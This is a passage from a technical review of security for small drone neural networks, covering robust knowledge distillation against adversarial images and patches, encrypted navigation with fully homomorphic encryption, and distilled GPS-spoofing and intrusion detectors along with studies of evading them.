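The first number in each name is the depth and the second is the width. The least robust teacher produced the best student, and the smallest teacher produced the worst, so neither robustness nor size predicts the outcome. The two teachers that produced poor students both stayed very confident on images crafted to fool the student. To test confidence separately, Lee and Chung mixed increasing amounts of the correct label into a good teacher's answers. As the mixture became more confident, the student became less stable under attack.

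Lee and Chung (2026) trace the problem to images that a small network cannot learn robustly. A large teacher may classify these images correctly by using features that the student can't represent. Suppose there are two classes, and the student gives the correct one a probability of 0.5 on such an image. Each training step changes the student's logit in proportion to the teacher's probability minus the student's. If the teacher's probability is 0.99, the difference starts at 0.49, and training keeps raising the logit until the student matches the teacher. Without the right features, the student can do this only by memorising accidental details of that image, which an attacker can then exploit on new images. If the teacher's probability is also 0.5, the difference is zero, so the logit doesn't change and the student relies on what it can learn.

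Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified two-layer network and a student built so that it cannot detect one feature. The student's error under attack approaches zero when the teacher is uncertain, but stays at about one half or more when the teacher is confident, even though the student has learned the useful feature. The proof shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how much of the failure in a real network it explains.

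Experiments on CIFAR-10 are good evidence that a teacher's confidence explains much of how well its students inherit robustness. Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. Students of a confident teacher became much less robust on test images, while students of an uncertain teacher hardly changed. They also compared a confident and an uncertain teacher across five distillation methods. The confident teacher had the higher robust accuracy (66.10% against 57.71%), but its students averaged 40.68%, compared with 50.59% for the uncertain teacher's students.

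Part of this difference depends on when training stops. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy between their peak and the end of training, compared with 0.5 points for the other students. If these figures were measured under PGD, as they were in the 2025 paper, stopping at the peak would reduce the PGD gap from 12.5 points to about 5.8. A developer with a badly chosen teacher can therefore avoid about half of the gap by testing the student's robustness during training and stopping at the peak.

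Lee and Chung suggest choosing a better teacher by training a single small network adversarially, collecting the images it fails on, and measuring each candidate teacher's entropy on them. Across 19 public models, this entropy predicted the student's robustness well, while the teacher's robust accuracy correlated negatively with the student's robustness. The choice of teacher probably matters even more for drones than for the ResNet-18 students in most of these tests, because the smaller MobileNetV2 had more unlearnable images than ResNet-18, and some drone networks, such as PULP-Frontnet, are several times smaller still.

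### CGARD and the pace of progress

*Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent method, CGARD. For every training image, it searches for two altered versions within the limit ε. The first is difficult for the student, and the second must leave the teacher at least as confident in the correct class as it is on the clean image. Training then moves the student's answer on the difficult image closer to the teacher's answers on both altered images.

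Li and colleagues reran the older methods with the same WideResNet teacher, which makes seven years of work comparable. The table gives results for MobileNetV2 under AutoAttack. AdaAD uses the teacher to search for the adversarial alteration to the input, and PeerAiD trains an additional network to teach the student.

| Method | Year | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
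| TRADES, no teacher | 2019 | 80.98% | 46.51% | 23.18% |
| ARD | 2019 | 81.80% | 48.67% | 26.02% |
| RSLAD | 2021 | 83.11% | 50.28% | 26.94% |
| AdaAD | 2023 | 83.86% | 49.95% | 25.55% |
| PeerAiD | 2024 | 82.12% | 48.76% | 26.92% |
| CGARD | 2026 | 82.19% | 50.86% | 27.66% |

CGARD's largest gain over the best earlier method was 0.72 percentage points on CIFAR-100, or 72 more images in a test set of 10,000. A single score near 27% has a standard error of about 45 images from chance alone, and Li and colleagues report no repeated training runs. But CGARD came first in all four combinations of network and dataset, so the improvement is probably real, if small. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 58 images but clean accuracy fell by 92.

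Better loss functions seem unlikely to improve robustness much further. RSLAD, a 2021 method, was still the strongest competing method on MobileNetV2 five years later. The teacher's own robust accuracy was 54.33% on CIFAR-10 and 29.19% on CIFAR-100, so its students had already inherited most of its robustness. More training data has made a bigger difference. Lee and Chung's list of public models includes a close variant of ResNet-18, trained with images from a generative model, that reaches 58.50% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.46% for CGARD's ResNet-18.

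### What a certificate adds

Certified robustness is a stronger guarantee than withstanding AutoAttack, which shows only that four particular attacks failed. For a given image, a verification program proves that no alteration within the limit ε can change the model's label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the label is correct and the proof succeeds.

The program has to prove that the correct class keeps the highest logit for every allowed alteration of the image. An exact check can take too long to be practical, so many methods use bounds. Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts with the range each colour value can take and calculates, layer by layer, the range each number in the network can take. Suppose the final ranges are 4 to 6 for "truck" and 1 to 3.5 for "bus". The lowest possible "truck" logit is 0.5 above the highest possible "bus" logit, so the image is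 certified. If the range for "bus" went up to 4.5, the proof would fail, but the network might still be safe, because the lowest "truck" and highest "bus" logits may never occur on the same altered image.

An attack therefore gives a loss that is at most the true worst case, and IBP gives one that is at least the true worst case. Melis and colleagues combine the two in a method called AD-CERT:

L = (1 − b) × KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x + δ) + b × CE(y, student's worst-case logits from IBP)

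The first part is ARD's distillation term at a temperature of 1. The second part, weighted by *b*, widens the margin that the verifier will check. The teachers were robust against attacks, but with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier could not certify any of the ten images tried on each teacher. On CIFAR-10, the students had a certified accuracy of 65.08% for alterations of up to 2/255 and 35.84% for alterations of up to 8/255.

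Most of AD-CERT's certified accuracy comes from IBP. MTL-IBP, an earlier method that uses ordinary adversarial training instead of distillation, reached certified accuracies of 64.41% and 35.41%, so distillation added well under one point. Distillation helped more with clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, where AD-CERT scored 40.06% and MTL-IBP 35.97%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes a rival method, CC-Dist, which trains the student to match the teacher's internal features. Its published clean accuracy is higher than AD-CERT's, and its certified accuracy is slightly lower. When Melis and colleagues reran CC-Dist with their own teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 64.60% to 59.80%, but they acknowledge that more tuning might close some of that gap.

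Training a model to be certifiable lowers its accuracy. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the AD-CERT student classified only 53.69% of clean images correctly, while its teacher classified 73.55% correctly. The teacher and student also had the same seven-layer design, so the experiments don't show that a small network can inherit certified robustness from a large one. The guarantee covers only small changes to pixel values. A printed patch changes a few pixels by far more than 8/255, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

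### KDAT: a detector that learns from its own copy

Printed patches are the more realistic threat to drones, which also need detectors more often than classifiers. *KDAT* (Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses distillation to protect detectors against such patches.

KDAT uses two copies of a trained detector, a teacher with frozen weights and a student. The teacher receives only images without patches, while the student receives the same images with and without patches. The loss combines the detector's normal training loss, which uses the correct boxes and labels, with three terms that compare the student with the teacher. These terms cover internal image features, class probabilities for matching areas of the image, and a quantity specific to the type of detector. For the feature comparison, the teacher's image has a black square where the student's has the patch, so the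 student learns to ignore the patch without having to infer what is behind it. On the two main datasets, tuning used only 200 clean images and their patched versions.

The table gives mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The first three rows use images from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with patches added to the image files. The last row uses photographs of shop products with real printed patches.

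| Detector and patch | Clean, before → after KDAT | Attacked, before → after KDAT |
|---|---|---|
| DETR, patch type seen in training | 0.589 → 0.613 | 0.352 → 0.501 |
| DETR, new patch type | 0.548 → 0.579 | 0.310 → 0.435 |
| Faster R-CNN, patch type seen in training | 0.483 → 0.506 | 0.229 → 0.344 |
| Faster R-CNN, printed patches | 0.969 → 0.956 | 0.568 → 0.788 |

KDAT avoids the usual loss of clean accuracy, whereas ordinary adversarial training of Faster R-CNN reduced the clean score in the third row to 0.351. KDAT also does not slow the detector, because it leaves the detector's structure unchanged. DETR took 34 milliseconds per image before and after, and Faster R-CNN took 43. PAD, another defence, finds and masks the patch in each image and took more than 42 seconds.

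However, KDAT's scores under attack overstate its robustness. On COCO, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues kept only attacked images that had fooled the undefended detector. A patch selected for its success against one set of weights will often do worse against another, even if the second is no more robust. The researchers also computed new patches against the defended detectors, which took only about 8% more steps for Faster R-CNN and 11% more for DETR. KDAT therefore looks useful against an attacker who must reuse old patches, but hardly slows one who has the defended weights, for example from a captured drone.

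In KDAT, the student is the same size as the teacher, so the method doesn't compress the model. A builder could apply it to an already small detector, but the experiments include no small detectors or aerial images.

### ARMOR: aerial detection from a few hundred images

Robust training on benchmarks also depends on more labelled images than a drone operator is likely to have. Aerial images are much larger than CIFAR-10 images, and somebody has to label them by hand for each site. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried adversarial training on fewer than 1,000 labelled images, but it was unstable and gave bad results in every setting. ARD and RSLAD contain the same inner attack, so they might well have the same problem.

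ARMOR involves no distillation. It trains a car detector to withstand patches on car roofs that make the cars disappear from its results, and it does so in three phases:

1. Ordinary fine-tuning on images from the site.
2. Training on images in which everything outside the labelled boxes is black and every car has a patch of random colours in the middle.
3. More of the same training, with the original backgrounds mixed back in.

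The black background keeps the detector from relying on the surroundings, and the random patches teach it to recognise a partly covered car. After the second phase, the detector produced many false detections in normal images, probably because it had learned to treat anything that wasn't black as a car. The third phase corrected this.

Wang and colleagues measured the detector's average confidence in cars that were present, with 0.50 as the usual threshold for a detection. The undefended detector was trained on other aerial photographs but none from the site. Transferred patches were computed on the undefended detector, and adapted patches were computed against the defence.

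| Images and detector | Patch | Undefended | Fine-tuned only | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera, YOLOv3 | None | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Fixed camera, YOLOv3 | Transferred | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Fixed camera, YOLOv3 | Adapted | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Fixed camera, YOLOv3 | Transferred, printed | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Moving drone, YOLOv3 | None | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Moving drone, YOLOv3 | Transferred | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
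| Moving drone, YOLOv3 | Adapted | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Fixed camera, YOLOv11n | None | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fixed camera, YOLOv11n | Transferred from YOLOv3 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

ARMOR gave up a little confidence on clean images and kept most of the rest under attack. The results against adapted patches are the strongest evidence, because KDAT did badly on this test. Wang and colleagues also varied the attack, and the most effective version, which started from a random pattern, did more damage, lowering average confidence to 0.48, just below the threshold. ARMOR also struggled with movement. In a trial with palm-sized toy cars and motion blur, its confidence on clean images was 0.65, compared with 0.95 for fine-tuning alone, although ARMOR still did much better with a printed patch.

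YOLOv11n is the detector most relevant to small drones. It has 3 million weights and takes up 5 megabytes, compared with 241 for YOLOv3. The evidence for it is weaker, because it was tested only against a patch computed on YOLOv3, not one computed on YOLOv11n itself. Without ARMOR, that patch lowered the fine-tuned detector's confidence by only 0.11, which left it above the threshold.

ARMOR needs no labels beyond those for ordinary fine-tuning. It also does not change the detector's structure, so it should not increase the processing time per image, though Wang and colleagues did not measure this.

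None of these methods has run on drone hardware. ARD, RSLAD and CGARD produced distilled models, but the researchers attacked them by editing image files. KDAT is distillation only in the loose sense that a network learns from a copy of itself, and its physical test used shop products. ARMOR used drone footage and, in a separate test, printed patches on real cars, but it didn't include a distilled model. A builder could combine these methods by distilling a robust detector into YOLOv11n on ARMOR's masked images, and would then need to compute patches against the finished student and time it on a Jetson. Lee and Chung's results suggest trying several teachers, including some that aren't the most robust.

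## Navigation on encrypted camera images

Robust training does not stop other people from reading the drone's images. Researchers at the University at Buffalo tried to keep a drone's camera images secret even from the computer that analyses them. Their first system, described in *Enhancing Privacy and Security of Autonomous UAV Navigation* (2024), was far too slow to fly a drone. *Towards Building Secure UAV Navigation with FHE-Aware Knowledge Distillation* (Kaushik, Jutla and Ratha, 2024) describes how they later used distillation to make it 18 times faster.

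### Adding two encrypted numbers

Ordinary encryption protects data while they are stored or sent, but a program has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), a server can calculate with the data without decrypting them. The owner then decrypts the result, which matches that of the same calculation on unencrypted data. The drone studies use a version of FHE called CKKS, which works with decimal numbers and gives approximate results.

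Kim, Choi and Ahn (2024), in *Cheddar*, write a CKKS ciphertext as a pair (b, a), where

b = −a × s + m + e

Here *m* is the message, *s* is the secret key, *a* is a fresh random number and *e* is a small random error. In a toy version, suppose *s* is 7 and numbers wrap around to 0 at 1,000, as a clock does at 12. The owner wants a server to add 2 and 3, and first multiplies both by 10 so the errors stay small in comparison.

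| Message | a | e | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, scaled to 20 | 123 | 1 | 160 |
| 3, scaled to 30 | 45 | 1 | 716 |
| Sum calculated by the server | 168 | | 876 |

The server adds the two columns without knowing *s*. The owner then calculates b + a × s = 876 + 1,176 = 2,052, which is 52 on the 1,000-number clock. Dividing by 10 gives 5.2, close to the correct answer of 5. Without the errors, anyone who knew one message could calculate the key from its ciphertext. Real systems replace *a* and *b* with polynomials that typically have 65,536 coefficients, and their clock has more than 10³⁰⁰ numbers.

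### Why neural networks are slow under encryption

Multiplication is harder than addition. Multiplying two ciphertexts produces a term in s², so the result has three parts instead of two, and the server needs an extra "evaluation key" to turn it back into a pair. The scale also grows, from 10 to 100 in the toy example. Reducing it uses up part of the clock's range, so a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before the server has to refresh it with a long calculation called bootstrapping. In the tests in *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026), bootstrapping took between 35% and 97% of the running time, depending on the task. Kim, Choi and Ahn put the overall slowdown from FHE at between a hundredfold and a millionfold.

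Activation functions, which a network applies between its layers, are another problem because CKKS supports only addition and multiplication, and functions built from these two operations are polynomials. ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, but the server has no way to check whether an encrypted number is positive. Tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, requires exponentials. Developers therefore replace each activation function with a polynomial that approximates it.

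A polynomial approximates an activation function only over a limited range. For example, x − x³/3 is close to tanh at x = 0.5, where it gives 0.458 and the true value is 0.462, but at x = 2 it gives −0.67 and the true value is 0.96. In the master's thesis *Enhancing Privacy and Security in AI using Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, which describes the drone system in detail, Kaushik (2024) used a polynomial of degree 8 that follows tanh between −2 and 2. For ReLU, Kaushik approximated a function that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and multiplied it by the input. Each of these polynomials needs several multiplications in a row, so every additional layer adds a lot of computation.

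### From twelve days to sixteen hours

The network takes three consecutive camera images of 50 by 50 pixels and outputs a navigation command. The researchers trained it without encryption, by reinforcement learning in Microsoft's AirSim simulator, and then rebuilt each part to accept encrypted images but left the weights unencrypted.

Kaushik chose distillation over other kinds of compression because it can remove whole layers. Pruning hardly shortens the running time of this type of network under FHE, according to the thesis, and quantisation is usually used with a different encryption scheme. The distillation had two steps. First, a student with one convolutional layer learned to extract the same image features as the teacher, which had three such layers. Kaushik then compressed the fully connected layers that turn these features into a decision. The table gives the time for one input,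 in seconds except in the last row.

| Part of the network | Teacher | After the first step | Final student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layers | 1,006,337 | 9,508 | 9,510 |
| Fully connected layers | 13,662 | 43,671 | 41,990 |
| Conversion to a flight command | 4,575 | 4,726 | 4,668 |
| Total | 11.9 days | 16.1 hours | 15.6 hours |

Replacing three convolutional layers with one made the convolutional part 106 times faster, which accounts for the entire gain. The fully connected layers became three times slower, perhaps because a single convolutional layer outputs more values, and they now take three quarters of the time. The second step saved only 3%.

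Some of the remaining time looks avoidable. The server can't pick out single numbers inside a ciphertext, so to add up *N* of them it shifts the whole list and adds it to a running total *N* − 1 times. In a chapter on face recognition, Kaushik shows that repeatedly folding the list in half and adding the halves is much faster. For 256 numbers, that would take 8 additions instead of 255. The drone network, as described, still uses the slow method for at least one layer.

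### What the R-squared score measures

The researchers judged accuracy by R-squared, which compares a set of outputs with reference values:

R² = 1 − Σ(reference − output)² / Σ(reference − mean reference)²

Suppose the reference commands are −1, 0 and 1, and the encrypted network outputs −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. The squared errors add up to 0.06 and the squared distances of the reference commands from their mean add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 0.06/2 = 0.97. A perfect match would give 1, and always outputting the mean would give 0.

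Measured against unencrypted results, the encrypted teacher scored 0.9631 and the final student 0.9499. The share of variance left unexplained rose by about a third, from 3.7% to 5.0%. The typical error was 19% of the normal spread of the commands for the teacher and 22% for the student. This loss of accuracy is modest given the 18-fold speedup.

However, the R² score measures how closely the networks' outputs agree, not how well a drone flies. Kaushik calculated it on a random sample of test images, and no drone followed the encrypted network's commands, even in the simulator. A few badly wrong commands among many good ones would barely lower R², but one of them could cause a crash. It is also unclear whether the encrypted student was compared with the unencrypted teacher or with its own unencrypted version. In the second case, the score would include errors from encryption but none from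 distillation.

### How long a drone has to react

The camera system in *Demonstrating ViSafe* (2025) can reliably detect an approaching six-rotor drone from 287 metres. If the two aircraft fly straight at each other at a combined 20 metres per second, they meet 14.35 seconds after detection. The encrypted student would need about 3,900 times that long to process one input.

*RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) estimates the distance at which a drone must detect an obstacle from the closing speed and the total delay. With a detection range of 287 metres and a delay of 15.6 hours, the closing speed could be at most five millimetres per second, even if the evasive manoeuvre took no time.

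The abstract of the distillation paper describes "real-time processing of encrypted UAV camera feeds", but the measured times contradict this. Kaushik's account of the experiments doesn't name the processor, so it is hard to say how much a better computer would have helped. The student model was distilled from a larger teacher, but the experiment was not run on a drone and involved no physical attack.

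### What the encryption protects

The thesis considers an attacker who intercepts messages between the drone and its navigation server. The drone encrypts its images, the server runs the network on the encrypted images, and only someone with the secret key can read the resulting command. To act on that command, the drone must either hold the key or receive the decrypted command from someone who does.

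Unlike ordinary encryption of the radio link, FHE protects the images and commands from the server's operator and from anyone who has broken into the server. This could matter to a police force that rents computing power from a company it doesn't fully trust. Both methods prevent an eavesdropper on the link from learning anything about the images or commands, but ordinary encryption does so with almost no delay.

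The system also depends on a radio link, which onboard models avoid. Moving the encrypted network onto the drone would not help, since the network would then be on the same machine as the readable images and the key. A captured drone would not contain the weights, but this is true of any model that runs on a server. If the drone contained the secret key, the enemy could read all recorded traffic encrypted with that key, unless encrypted storage protected it.

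Kaushik also argues that an attacker who obtained the weights from the server could not reconstruct the network, because the server stores them as matrices and polynomials rather than as a labelled sequence of layers. This is doubtful, because an intruder who can copy the weights can probably also copy the server's software, which has to apply the matrices in the right order.

Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing a message. In the toy example, an attacker who adds 10 to the server's *b* changes it from 876 to 886, and the owner decrypts 6.2 instead of 5.2. The attacker needs neither the key nor the original numbers. Digital signatures can reveal such changes on the radio link, but a dishonest server could sign a wrong result.

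An adversarial patch passes through the encryption unharmed. The camera photographs the patch along with everything else, and the drone encrypts the whole image. If *f* is the original network, *F* its encrypted version, *x* the image and δ the change caused by the patch, then

decrypt(F(encrypt(x + δ))) ≈ f(x + δ)

The closer the encrypted network is to the original, the more faithfully it reproduces the error. Kaushik acknowledges that the approach doesn't protect against adversarial images. The patch might do more damage than usual if it pushed a value outside the range in which a polynomial approximates its activation function well, though the Buffalo group did not test this. Encryption also makes the attack harder to notice, because a monitoring program on the server can't read the images.

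### Faster encrypted inference

Encrypted inference has become much faster since 2024. Researchers often measure its speed by running ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on one 32-by-32-pixel colour image. The results in the table come from several implementations, so not all of the differences are due to hardware. The processor time comes from *Orion* (2023), a software framework for encrypted networks, and the Ascend time comes from *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The B200 result uses software from *Theodosian* (2025).

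| Hardware | Time per image |
|---|---|
| One thread of a server processor | 301 seconds |
| Huawei Ascend 910B4 | 9.87 seconds |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.50 seconds |
| Nvidia B200 | 0.47 seconds |
| Specialised chip designed by Kim, Ji and colleagues, simulated | 0.03–0.04 seconds |

In March 2026, Intel demonstrated Heracles, a chip it built to run FHE. According to The Stack's *Is fully homomorphic encryption, cryptography's holy grail, inching closer to mainstream use*, it runs FHE about 5,000 times faster than Intel's best processors. The same speedup would let the Buffalo student model return a result in about 11 seconds, leaving three seconds to avoid the oncoming drone. This estimate is rough because nobody has run the model on such a chip and the processor it originally ran on is unknown.

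Speed may therefore soon stop being the main objection to encrypted navigation with a very small network on a powerful server. Larger images remain difficult because, as Kim and colleagues note, *Orion* needs hundreds of gigabytes of prepared data for images of the size used in ImageNet, more than their simulated chip could hold even with next-generation memory. The chip would also use 117 to 148 watts, which is easy to supply on the ground but far too much for a small drone's computer. The network would still have to run on a server, so jamming would still cut the drone off from it. Faster calculation also wouldn't protect the network against patches.

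### Later uses on drones

Later drone projects have mostly used FHE for less urgent tasks than steering. In *Privacy-Preserving Drone Navigation Through Homomorphic Encryption for Collision Avoidance* (Luedeman, Baum and colleagues, 2025), delivery drones compare encrypted flight paths to find where they might collide, without revealing their customers' addresses. The tests ran on virtual machines with limited computing power and used no camera images.

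Zhou, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *A Privacy-Preserving UAV-Assisted Secure Wireless Communication and Computing System*, implemented FHE on a DJI Matrice 300. One drone generates the keys, and a second uses encrypted data from two parties to calculate credit assessments. The calculations are weighted sums, matrix products and decision trees, all much simpler than a deep neural network. Encrypting the data took 0.56 seconds on the drone's two processor cores. At that rate, a drone could encrypt fewer than two inputs a second, although a system designed for camera images could use smaller ciphertexts.

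*Secure and Efficient UAV-Based Face Detection via Homomorphic Encryption and Edge Computing* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2025) applies homomorphic encryption to a task that suits it better than navigation, because the drone never needs the result itself. The drone photographs faces, encrypts the images and sends them to a nearby server, and a control station decrypts the results. The drone carries only a public key, which can encrypt images but not decrypt them, so an enemy who captured it could not use the key to read earlier transmissions. The researchers report accuracy within one percentage point of the unencrypted network's, but they have tested the system only in simulation.

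## Distilled detectors for spoofing and intrusion

Encryption keeps a drone's data secret but can't show whether a sensor reading was true. A separate neural network can monitor the drone's sensor readings and messages for signs of an attack. It has to run throughout the flight alongside the drone's other software, so several groups have used distillation to shrink these detectors.

### Predicting where the drone should be

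A satellite-navigation receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. In GPS spoofing, an attacker transmits false signals that the receiver accepts as genuine, so it calculates a wrong position. Jamming stops the receiver from calculating a position at all, which the flight software can easily detect, but spoofing produces a position that looks normal. If spoofing makes a hovering drone appear to have drifted ten metres east, the flight software moves the drone ten metres west.

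False GPS signals don't affect a drone's accelerometers, which measure its motion directly. Ren, Restivo and colleagues (2023) used this fact to detect spoofing in *Knowledge Distillation-Based GPS Spoofing Detection for Small UAV*. Their detector predicts the drone's position from six numbers, three for its GPS position and three for its acceleration, and raises an alarm if the GPS position is too far from the prediction. Basic physics can also predict the position, but noise in the accelerometers then causes many false alarms, so they used a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier readings.

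They planned to train this network on a ground station and distil it into a student for the drone. The student has two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 units, and no memory of earlier readings. If its layers are fully connected, it has only 275 parameters. It is trained on two errors, the distance between its prediction and the teacher's, and the distance between its prediction and the true position.

Ren and colleagues distilled two other recurrent networks, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) and a simple recurrent network. They tested all six models on a recording of one spoofed flight. The delays below are correct only if the recording's timestamps are in microseconds, which is usual for flight logs but not stated in the paper.

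| Teacher | Size, teacher → student | Memory in use, teacher → student | Delay before the alarm, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 72.7 → 3.0 kB | 390 → 267 MB | 0.9 → 26.9 seconds |
| GRU | 57.8 → 3.0 kB | 391 → 267 MB | 13.9 → 27.9 seconds |
| Simple recurrent network | 27.7 → 3.0 kB | 390 → 267 MB | 17.9 → 29.9 seconds |

The LSTM's student is 96% smaller than its teacher, but memory use fell by only about a third, probably because most of the memory holds the software that runs the network. The delay is a more serious problem, because a drone flying at 10 metres per second covers about 270 metres in the time the student took to raise an alarm. The three students' delays differed by no more than three seconds, although their teachers' differed by 17. The student's simple design therefore probably affects the delay more than the choice of teacher does, and a student with some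 memory of earlier readings might react sooner.

Ren and colleagues tested a distilled student on a recording from a real drone that received false radio signals. One spoofed flight is too few to estimate a detection rate, and they report no accuracy percentage, running time or power consumption for the student. They ran the tests on a workstation and left trials on compact hardware to future research.

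### Smaller detectors since 2023

Later studies have tested distilled detectors on more data and, in one case, on the kind of computer that drones carry. The survey *AI-driven Intrusion Detection for UAV in Smart Urban Ecosystems* (2026) describes work by Wisanwanichthan and Thammawichai in which the student models had 92–95% fewer parameters than their teachers. On drone data that included GPS spoofing and jamming, the students' F1 scores were above 98%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of attacks detected. Despite being much smaller, the students ran only 7–11% faster than their teachers.

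*Federated Lightweight Intrusion Detection in Drone Swarms with Knowledge Distillation* (Alruwaili and Tunc, 2026) tested a detector that looks for attacks in drones' network traffic, such as floods of messages or an intruder altering messages between a drone and its controller. The test used five Raspberry Pi 4 computers, each standing in for one drone in a swarm. Each computer trains a student model on its own traffic and sends only the model's weights to a ground station. The ground station averages the weights, improves the resulting model by distillation from a larger teacher model, and sends it back.

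The student took up 0.11 megabytes, compared with 0.23 for the larger network, and average processor use during training fell from 17% to 12%. Memory use hardly changed, which Alruwaili and Tunc attribute mainly to the surrounding software. The student was about 98.6% accurate, compared with about 97% for the larger network trained across the same computers without distillation. It was tested on recorded traffic from real drones, not in flight. The detector examines only network traffic, so it cannot directly replace the spoofing detector.

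### Evading a detector

A detector classifies readings as "normal" or "attack" and, like any classifier, makes mistakes. An attack can differ somewhat from normal flight, as long as it falls on the "normal" side of the detector's boundary and still does what the attacker wants. With a detector like that of Ren and colleagues, for example, a small error in the reported position may stay below the alarm threshold.

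In *Impact of Query and Non-Query Black-Box Evasion Attacks on UAV Intrusion Detection*, Aboelmagd, Mishra and colleagues at Florida State University and Tennessee Tech University tested this on five detectors. They used two datasets from small DJI Tello EDU drones. The defender's dataset has 65 measurements per sample, 31 about the flight and 34 about the wireless traffic. It covers normal flights and flights in which false data diverted the drone. The attacker's is a public dataset from a similar setup, with 53 measurements per sample from 35 normal and 40 attacked flights.

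The attacker did not know the detectors' weights or training data. In the transfer attacks, the attacker trained a substitute model on the public dataset and used that model to compute the alterations. In the query attacks, the attacker instead sent samples repeatedly to the real detector and saw its answers. One query attack used only the detector's decision, and the other also used its confidence score. The table shows the share of attack samples that each detector caught. A random forest combines many decision trees, and a support vector machine separates two classes with a single boundary.

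| Detector | Ordinary false-data attack | Transfer attacks | Query attack, decision only | Query attack, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.4% | 8.5–9.2% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Support vector machine | 95.9% | 36.2–68.3% | 40.5% | 36.1% |
| Feedforward network | 99.4% | 76.7–80.8% | 89.8% | 47.5% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 54.2–73.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 34.8–68.6% | 39.3% | 32.0% |

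Aboelmagd and colleagues conclude that query attacks do more damage than transfer attacks and are more realistic. Their results support the claim about damage only for the query attack that used confidence scores. The decision-only attack did less damage than the better transfer attack against each of the five detectors. The claim about realism is doubtful for a detector on a drone, because outsiders can't normally see the detector's outputs. An attacker would need a captured drone or an identical one, and might then be able to read the weights too.

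It is also unclear how many of the missed samples were real attacks, because the paper's formulas create each evasive sample by altering a benign one. If the experiments followed these formulas, some of the missed samples were slightly altered normal readings, which a detector may be right to let through. The feedforward network's false-alarm rate raises a similar doubt. It rose from 0.29% to 26.5% in one test, although changing only the attack samples could not affect how the network classified normal ones. The results are decent evidence that small changes can reverse a detector's decision, but weaker evidence that a diverted drone would go unnoticed.

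The study tested no defence and suggests adversarial training and certified methods for future work. Richeson, Aboelmagd and colleagues tested a defence in a related paper from the same two universities, *Ensemble Learning-Based Intrusion Detection System for Aerial Base Stations*. They combined a transformer with an LSTM and trained the pair only on normal flights, so that it would flag anything unusual. In white-box tests with flight and traffic data together, evasion lowered the pair's accuracy from 94.5% to between 90.3% and 93.3%, and that of a transformer on its own from 98.9% to between 76.3% and 87.0%. The pair was therefore much more robust but 4.4 percentage points less accurate without evasion.

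Neither study used distilled detectors. The drones and the original false-data attacks were real, but the researchers made the evasive changes by editing the recorded numbers. A real attacker would have to produce wireless traffic and flight movements that resulted in the edited numbers.

### Explaining a flight policy's decisions

A detector can check how the flight network uses its input instead of checking the input itself. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hickling, Aouf and Spencer, 2022) tests this on a simulated drone that flies around obstacles. The drone's flight policy, the network that chooses its movements, receives depth images and the direction and distance of the goal. The paper uses Shapley values, which come from game theory, to measure how much each input contributed to a decision.

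Suppose the policy turns the drone right at 20 degrees per second when it has only the image, and left at 10 when it has only the goal's direction. With both, it turns right at 14, and with neither, it flies straight. Adding the image changes the turn by 20 if the image comes first and by 24 if it comes second, so the image's Shapley value is the average, 22. The goal's direction contributes −10 or −6, so its Shapley value is −8. The two values add up to the actual turn of 14. An attack can leave an image looking almost the same but change which parts of it affect the turn, and this alters the Shapley values.

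The attack altered the depth images for five steps in a row, at random moments. The share of completed courses fell from 97% to 35%, but part of that drop came from switching off an extra layer that steers the drone away from obstacles. Hickling and colleagues used this layer for the 97% result but not during the attack. Without the layer or an attack, the drone completed 80% of courses, so 80% to 35% is the fairer comparison.

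The first of two attack detectors examined a Shapley value for every pixel. It was 80% accurate, but calculating the values took at least 13 seconds per step. The second used an LSTM to follow 48 values from a layer inside the policy over ten steps. It was about 90% accurate and added only 0.02 seconds to the 0.056 seconds the policy needed for a decision. Some of the missed attacks may have been harmless, since only about 61% of attacks changed the drone's turn rate by at least 30 degrees per second.

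The detector needs no changes to the policy, so a developer could add it to an existing drone. But the detector is also a neural network, and Hickling and colleagues left attacks on it to future work. The policy was not distilled, and the attack altered digital images in a simulator.

### Correcting the prediction

Hickling and colleagues note that their system cannot recover the correct decision after it detects an attack. *DPAD* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attempts this recovery for networks that predict a drone's path or condition from a series of measurements. It first estimates how strongly an attacker has altered the data, then passes the data to the original network or to a defensive one suited to an attack of that strength.

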